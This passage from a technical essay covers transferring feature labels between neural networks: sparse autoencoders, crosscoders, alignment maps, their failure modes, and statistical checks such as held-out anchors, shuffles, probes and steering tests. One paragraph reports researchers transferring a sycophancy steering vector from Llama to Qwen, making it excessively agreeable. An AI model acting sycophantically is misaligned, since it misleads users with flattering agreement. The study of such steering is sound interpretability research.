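If A does not distinguish phishing from fake invoices at all, its activations cannot help the engineer tell B's features apart. Such gaps seem to be real, because when Chen and colleagues stitched Gemma models together, the larger model's later layers did poorly on the smaller model's activations.

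Fewer controlled experiments have tested how labels split as networks grow. In the closest evidence, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on the same network share a smaller fraction of their features as their dictionaries get larger. Overlap was also lower in Llama 3 8B than in smaller models, but its SAEs were larger too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of network size from that of SAE size.

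A larger dictionary can also cause a general feature to miss some of the inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which an SAE had one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature could fail to activate on "lion" because the specific one already covered it. Similarly, a general scam feature in B could fail to activate on "Nigerian Prince" emails. A's label would look right for B's feature but would be wrong about the best-known kind of scam. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of such gaps in their own SAEs, although the available test may not suit the part of the network they studied.

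### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder avoids comparing two separately trained dictionaries. It computes one list of feature activities, f, from both networks' activations on the same input, and rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

ĥ_A = D_A f + c_A, and ĥ_B = D_B f + c_B

Column j of D_A and column j of D_B give the directions of feature j in the two networks, so one label can serve both without a separate map. If column j of D_B is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to B, and researchers call it exclusive to A.

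The number of exclusive features depends heavily on how the crosscoder is trained. The original version adds a penalty equal to each feature's activity times the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make shared features look exclusive.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature with activity 1 should have a direction of length 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If training minimises the squared error plus the length, it shortens each direction by 0.5, stopping at zero. The chat direction shrinks to 1.5 and the base direction disappears, so the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

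The other problem is splitting, where training produces two exclusive features, one for each model, instead of one shared feature. A shared feature with length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two exclusive features of length 1 have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

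The original-style crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model. Comparing how much of each model's activity these features could explain showed that most were not specific to the chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features, largely avoided both problems. Splitting a shared feature takes up two places under that limit instead of one.

Between very different networks, a crosscoder can instead count too many features as shared, because training favours features that help to rebuild both networks' activations and so reduce the loss twice. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, and considerably more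 exclusive to the ordinary one. But these three groups were not clearly separated, and the paper concludes that the standard method overestimates what such models share.

Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with this bias by reserving some features for each model and setting their directions in the other model to zero. In artificial data with known features, this recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it also wrongly flagged more shared features as exclusive. They chose to reserve 5% of the features when comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, so that figure does not measure how much the models differ.

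Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature changed its own model's answers, but moving the feature into the other model with a separately fitted linear map had almost no effect. This means that Llama has no single direction that a linear map can match to Qwen's Party-alignment feature, though Llama may still have the concept, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out. Most of the other reserved features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the meaningful ones were missing when the researchers trained with another random seed.

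The shared features can also be used to translate a steering vector from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, from Llama. They found the shared features closest to it and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones. In the examples they show, steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

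*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to several networks, with one shared set of concepts and a separate decoder for each network. As with a crosscoder, the engineer could label each concept once. But these methods require running the same inputs, usually many of them, through every network. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, so an engineer with 50 shared emails would have too little data to train a crosscoder.

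### Which failures can be repaired?

The table shows what each of the engineer's main options could do about each problem.

| Problem | More anchors | A more flexible map | A partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from one network | No | No | Avoids a false label |
| Concept rare in one network's training data | Partly | No | Avoids a false label |
| Different mix of topics in training | Often | Sometimes | Only for missing topics |
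| Different architecture or objective | Often | Often | For concepts without a counterpart |
| Wrongly paired tokens or layers | No | No | No |
| Concept on a curve | If they cover the curve | Yes, if the curves differ in shape | No |
| Finer distinctions in the larger network | No | No | Only if it allows one-to-many matches |
| Different SAE features | No | No | Avoids a false label |

More anchors help most when both networks represent the concept but the method cannot match their representations, as with English and Finnish. Extra examples of a rare concept can improve the map between the networks, but they cannot make an undertrained network's representation of that concept more reliable.

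A more flexible map helps when the two spaces have the same content in a different shape. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the embedding spaces of more distantly related languages are less similar in shape. Its method loosens the requirement that the map be a rotation, and combines a small dictionary with many unpaired words. It gave the best results at the time on 15 of 18 language pairs, and did particularly well when the two spaces differed in shape. When B lacks the concept, this flexibility is a risk, because a flexible map can more easily fit A's scams to B's adverts.

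The engineer has to make some fixes before fitting a map. *IsoVec* (2022) adds terms to the training loss for word vectors that push a new space towards the geometry of an existing one. With this change, a linear map worked for some pairs of spaces where earlier methods had failed, including pairs trained on different kinds of text. A company could try something similar when it trains B, though B might perform somewhat worse as a result. It cannot do this for a network that is already trained.

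SAE mismatches are easier to address, because the engineer can train several SAEs on B with different seeds and look for A's feature in all of them. A feature with a 40% chance of appearing in each SAE has a 92% chance of appearing in at least one of five, but a feature with a 5% chance in each has only a 23% chance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much of the network's activity as an ordinary one, and more of its features were stable. But an engineer who keeps only reproducible features may discard the scam feature if it is rare.

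## How can a wrong transfer be detected?

An alignment algorithm returns a map whether or not the two datasets have anything in common. With 50 anchors and 2,000 dimensions, a least-squares map fits the anchors exactly even if someone pairs the emails at random, so a training error of zero is not evidence that the map is correct. Restricting the map to a rotation helps little, because 50 unrelated vectors in 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, and a rotation can carry 50 perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other 50 such vectors, in any order.

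Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give an extreme example in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using random noise. They drew ten random vectors, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and scattered 6,000 points around each. They then trained a small connecting layer to feed these points into the later layers of a digit classifier. The stitched network did at least as well as the original classifier, although the points did not come from images. The connecting layer only had to send each cluster to a region that the later layers classify as the matching digit.

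Biologists who merge measurements of different cells face the same danger. The 2024 paper *Principled and interpretable alignability testing and integration of single-cell data* introduces a statistical test of whether two datasets should be aligned at all, which it describes as missing from the field. In *Kernel Spectral Joint Embeddings for High-Dimensional Noisy Datasets using Duo-Landmark Integral Operators*, Ding and Ma (2024) first screen their data by embedding all the points together and checking how well the two datasets mix in each neighbourhood. They stop if a large share of the points clearly differ. Their datasets have the same features, but two latent spaces do not, so the engineer would have to map A's vectors into B's space before checking. This could expose scams that land in an empty part of B's space, but not scams that land among adverts.

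### Hot and cold exchanged

A map can pass several sensible checks and still get almost every label wrong. Suppose both networks place five temperature words at the same positions on a line, and a method without anchors returns the map x → −x.

| Word in A | Position in A | Position after the map | B's word there |
|---|---|---|---|
| freezing | −2 | 2 | boiling |
| cold | −1 | 1 | hot |
| mild | 0 | 0 | mild |
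| hot | 1 | −1 | cold |
| boiling | 2 | −2 | freezing |

The map preserves every distance, and applying the reverse map returns every word to its starting point. The mapped words also occupy exactly the same positions as B's words. Vec2vec's training rewards all three properties, so it could not rule out this map, and Gromov–Wasserstein matching would find no mismatch either.

A single anchor away from the centre is enough to distinguish the correct map from the reflection when there is no noise. The correct map sends "freezing" to its true position in B, while the reflection misses by 4. "Mild" is useless as an anchor because both maps send it to 0. An anchor near the centre helps little if positions in B are noisy. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the engineer picks the wrong map 31% of the time for an anchor at 0.5, 16% at 1, and 2% at 2. In a real latent space,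 50 invoices used as anchors could fix the map along every direction in which invoices differ and still not determine which end of the scam direction is which.

Trained networks make this kind of mistake. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate between two collections of images without paired examples. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that if the outputs only have to resemble the target collection, a network can pair images from the two collections arbitrarily. CycleGAN therefore also requires that translating an image to the other collection and back returns the original.

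Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that this is still not enough. Let G translate from the first collection to the second, and F translate back. Let φ be a symmetry of the first collection, meaning a rearrangement that leaves its distribution unchanged. If the translation now applies φ before G, the outputs have the same distribution as before. If the return trip undoes φ at the end, it still gives

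φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

The loss is therefore zero for both solutions. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The natural solution was to leave each digit unchanged, but the network learned to swap some of them, such as 2 and 6. The researchers also translated between two types of brain scan. Flipping the outputs from left to right raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01 but made the squared error against the true scans roughly seven to eleven times as large.

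### Held-out anchors

The engineer can fit the map on 30 of the 50 shared emails and test it on the other 20 by checking whether each mapped email lands closest to its own vector in B. This test detects the reflection as long as some of the 20 emails lie away from the centre.

A map that fails on one email in seven could still get 20 out of 20 right by luck. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of a perfect score is p²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.86. The table gives the lowest plausible accuracy for each result, using a one-sided 95% bound.

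| Held-out pairs | All correct | One wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |
| 300 | 99% | 98% |

These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If the 20 emails come from five conversations, and the emails in each conversation succeed or fail together, the engineer effectively has five results, and the bound drops to 55%. If the engineer used held-out pairs to choose a layer or a type of map, the final test also needs fresh pairs, because the chosen option may have scored best partly by luck.

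### Shuffled and resampled anchors

A score means little until the engineer knows what the same procedure would give for meaningless pairs. The control is to shuffle B's vectors among the training anchors, refit the map, and test it on the same held-out pairs. If m of K shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is

(1 + m)/(K + 1)

which is the formula that Gröger and colleagues use in their permutation calibration of similarity scores. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.01. Each shuffle should repeat the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer.

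This control shows that the real pairs contain usable information, but that information may be very coarse. A map that gets only the topic right will easily beat a full shuffle. A stricter control shuffles emails only within their topic, which keeps the topic and loses everything else. If the real map does no better than this stricter control, the engineer has no evidence that the map can separate scams from adverts within unwanted mail.

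Resampling the anchors tests the mapping of a particular direction. The engineer draws 50 anchors at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, refits the map, and applies it to A's scam direction. After 200 rounds, the engineer compares the mapped directions. If their cosines with each other are low, the anchors do not determine where the scam direction goes. With a least-squares map, mapped directions with lengths close to zero are also a warning.

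Stable results can still be wrong. If a filter removed every scam before it reached B, none of the 200 samples contains a scam, and the alignments fitted to them may all map the scam direction towards adverts.

### Agreement with a probe trained in B

The engineer can test the label more directly by collecting new scams and honest emails, training a probe on B's activations, and comparing its scores with those of the transferred probe. Comparing scores on new emails is better than comparing the probes' directions, since two probes can point in fairly different directions and still rank emails alike.

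The two probes may also agree because they share a mistake. Smith and colleagues showed how easily this can happen with digit images in which every digit had its own background colour. One network had learned to classify by shape and another by colour. Connecting the colour network's early layers to the shape network's later layers produced a network that was more accurate than the shape network alone. Colour and shape always agreed in the test images, so the test could not show which one a network relied on.

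In the engineer's emails, pushiness could have the same role as colour. Suppose 90% of scams are pushy and 10% of honest emails are. A probe that detects only pushiness scores 90% on a test set with equal numbers of scams and honest emails. It scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of pushy scams, calm scams, pushy honest emails and calm honest emails. The engineer should therefore use sets balanced in this second way, both for training the new probe and for the comparison.

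The engineer can build probes in B for a sample of the concepts, since building one for every concept would defeat the purpose of transfer. If 59 labels drawn at random from several thousand all pass, and the test is reliable, then at least 95% of the labels are probably right, by the same calculation as before. Rare concepts need their own sample.

### Intervening on the transferred direction

None of these tests shows whether the direction affects what B does. To find out, the engineer can add the transferred scam direction to B's activations, check whether the output becomes more scam-like, and repeat this with random directions of the same length.

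In the steering tests of Puri and colleagues, random directions scored between 1.4 and 7.4 depending on the model and layer, partly because the score uses whichever steering strength worked best. The engineer should give the random directions the same choice of strengths as the transferred direction.

Steering can succeed even when the map is inaccurate. At layer 12 of Llama, a map based on correlation had half the average precision of the Procrustes map (0.19 against 0.38), yet it steered slightly better (40.8 against 37.2). A direction can produce text about a concept even if it points only partly towards that concept. Beating a random direction is also easy, so the engineer should compare the scam direction with a close rival, such as the transferred direction for adverts. If both make B write scams equally well, the label "online scams and fraudulent emails" is too specific.

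Steering may also push activations to values they never normally reach. As a check, the engineer can remove the scam component from B's activations on real scam emails. If B still handles the emails the same way, it probably does not rely on that direction.

### Why a good average can hide a failure

Suppose one email in 200 is a scam, and a map is right for 99% of ordinary emails but never for scams. Its overall accuracy is 98.5%. A random test set of 20 emails would probably contain no scams, so the engineer would not see the failure. Accuracy on scams should therefore be measured separately, and with more than a few examples. Even if the map were right for all 20 scams in a test set, this would show with 95% confidence only that its accuracy on scams is at least 86%.

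The choice of score can hide the same problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests evaluation scores with missing or extra concept labels. The engineer can apply this idea by deleting half of the scam tags from a test set and checking whether the score changes. With five scams in 1,000 emails, a detector that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate, and losing two or three tags changes its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The share of scams that the detector finds is much more useful.

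Holding out more of the shared emails does not help if none of them contains the concept. The 50 shared emails contain no scams, so however the engineer divides them, the test covers only ordinary mail. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) discusses a similar failure in a network trained to represent the shape and size of a figure that was always in the centre of the picture. When the figure moved towards the edges, the values for shape and size also began to reveal its position, which a test on centred figures could not have detected.

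To check how well the map handles a concept with no anchors, the engineer can remove a whole topic, such as invoices, from the anchors, refit the map, and test it on invoices alone. If the map fails on several topics tested this way, the engineer has no reason to trust it on scams. Success is only indirect evidence that the map works on scams, because scams may differ more from the remaining anchors than invoices do.

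### What makes a name correct?

All these tests presuppose some idea of what a correct label is. Marconato and colleagues define it through a game of name transfer. A person has concepts with names, and a network has internal variables without names. The person changes one concept at a time, like turning a knob, and watches which variable responds. The name carries over if two conditions hold:

- The variable depends on only one of the person's concepts. While that concept stays fixed, changing the others has no effect on the variable.
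- As the concept increases, the variable's average value always rises or always falls.

The reflected temperature scale passes both conditions, because the second allows a scale that always falls. The name "temperature" is then correct for the whole line, but the map puts "hot" at the wrong end. Marconato and colleagues allow stricter versions of the second condition, and for a label such as "hot" or "scam" the engineer should require the value to rise.

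The mistransferred probe from the earlier example, which computes pushiness plus twice the fraud value, fails the first condition. The engineer can test for this by rewriting an email to be pushier but no more fraudulent, and checking whether the score changes.

Some concepts do affect each other, however. Heating metal changes its colour, so a person would expect a network's value for colour to change as well, but painting the metal should not change its temperature. Similarly, a more fraudulent email will usually contain a request for money, but adding such a request to an honest invoice should not raise its scam score.

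Checking names this way takes much less work when each concept already has its own variable. With ten yes-or-no concepts, ten changes are then enough to find every match. If the network mixes the concepts together, Marconato and colleagues estimate that it could take up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) examples.

Alignment is how well the extracted concept matches the person's concept, and faithfulness is how well it matches the network's own representation. Agreement with a carefully built probe is mainly evidence of alignment, while intervention tests faithfulness. Alignment also depends on the person, since a customer may consider a misleading but legal offer a scam and a fraud investigator may not.

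### When to withhold a label

Leaving a feature unlabelled is often better than guessing its label. Marconato and colleagues describe GlanceNets, networks that similarly make no prediction when an input contains a concept absent from training.

How sure the engineer needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong label costs c times as much as labelling the feature afresh. Keeping a label that has probability p of being right then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, against 1 for starting again, so the engineer should keep it only if

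p > 1 − 1/c

If a wrong label is ten times as harmful, p has to exceed 90%. A perfect score on 29 held-out scams would be enough to show this, but 20 would be too few. For an auditor who relies on the label to catch fraud, c could easily be 100, which would require 299 correct answers in a row.

The engineer should withhold a label without any such calculation if resampling changes the direction greatly, if the anchors include no examples of the concept and the rehearsals with other topics failed, or if steering works no better than with random directions. The engineer can still record the best match as a suggestion for whoever labels B's features later, as long as it is clearly marked as untested.
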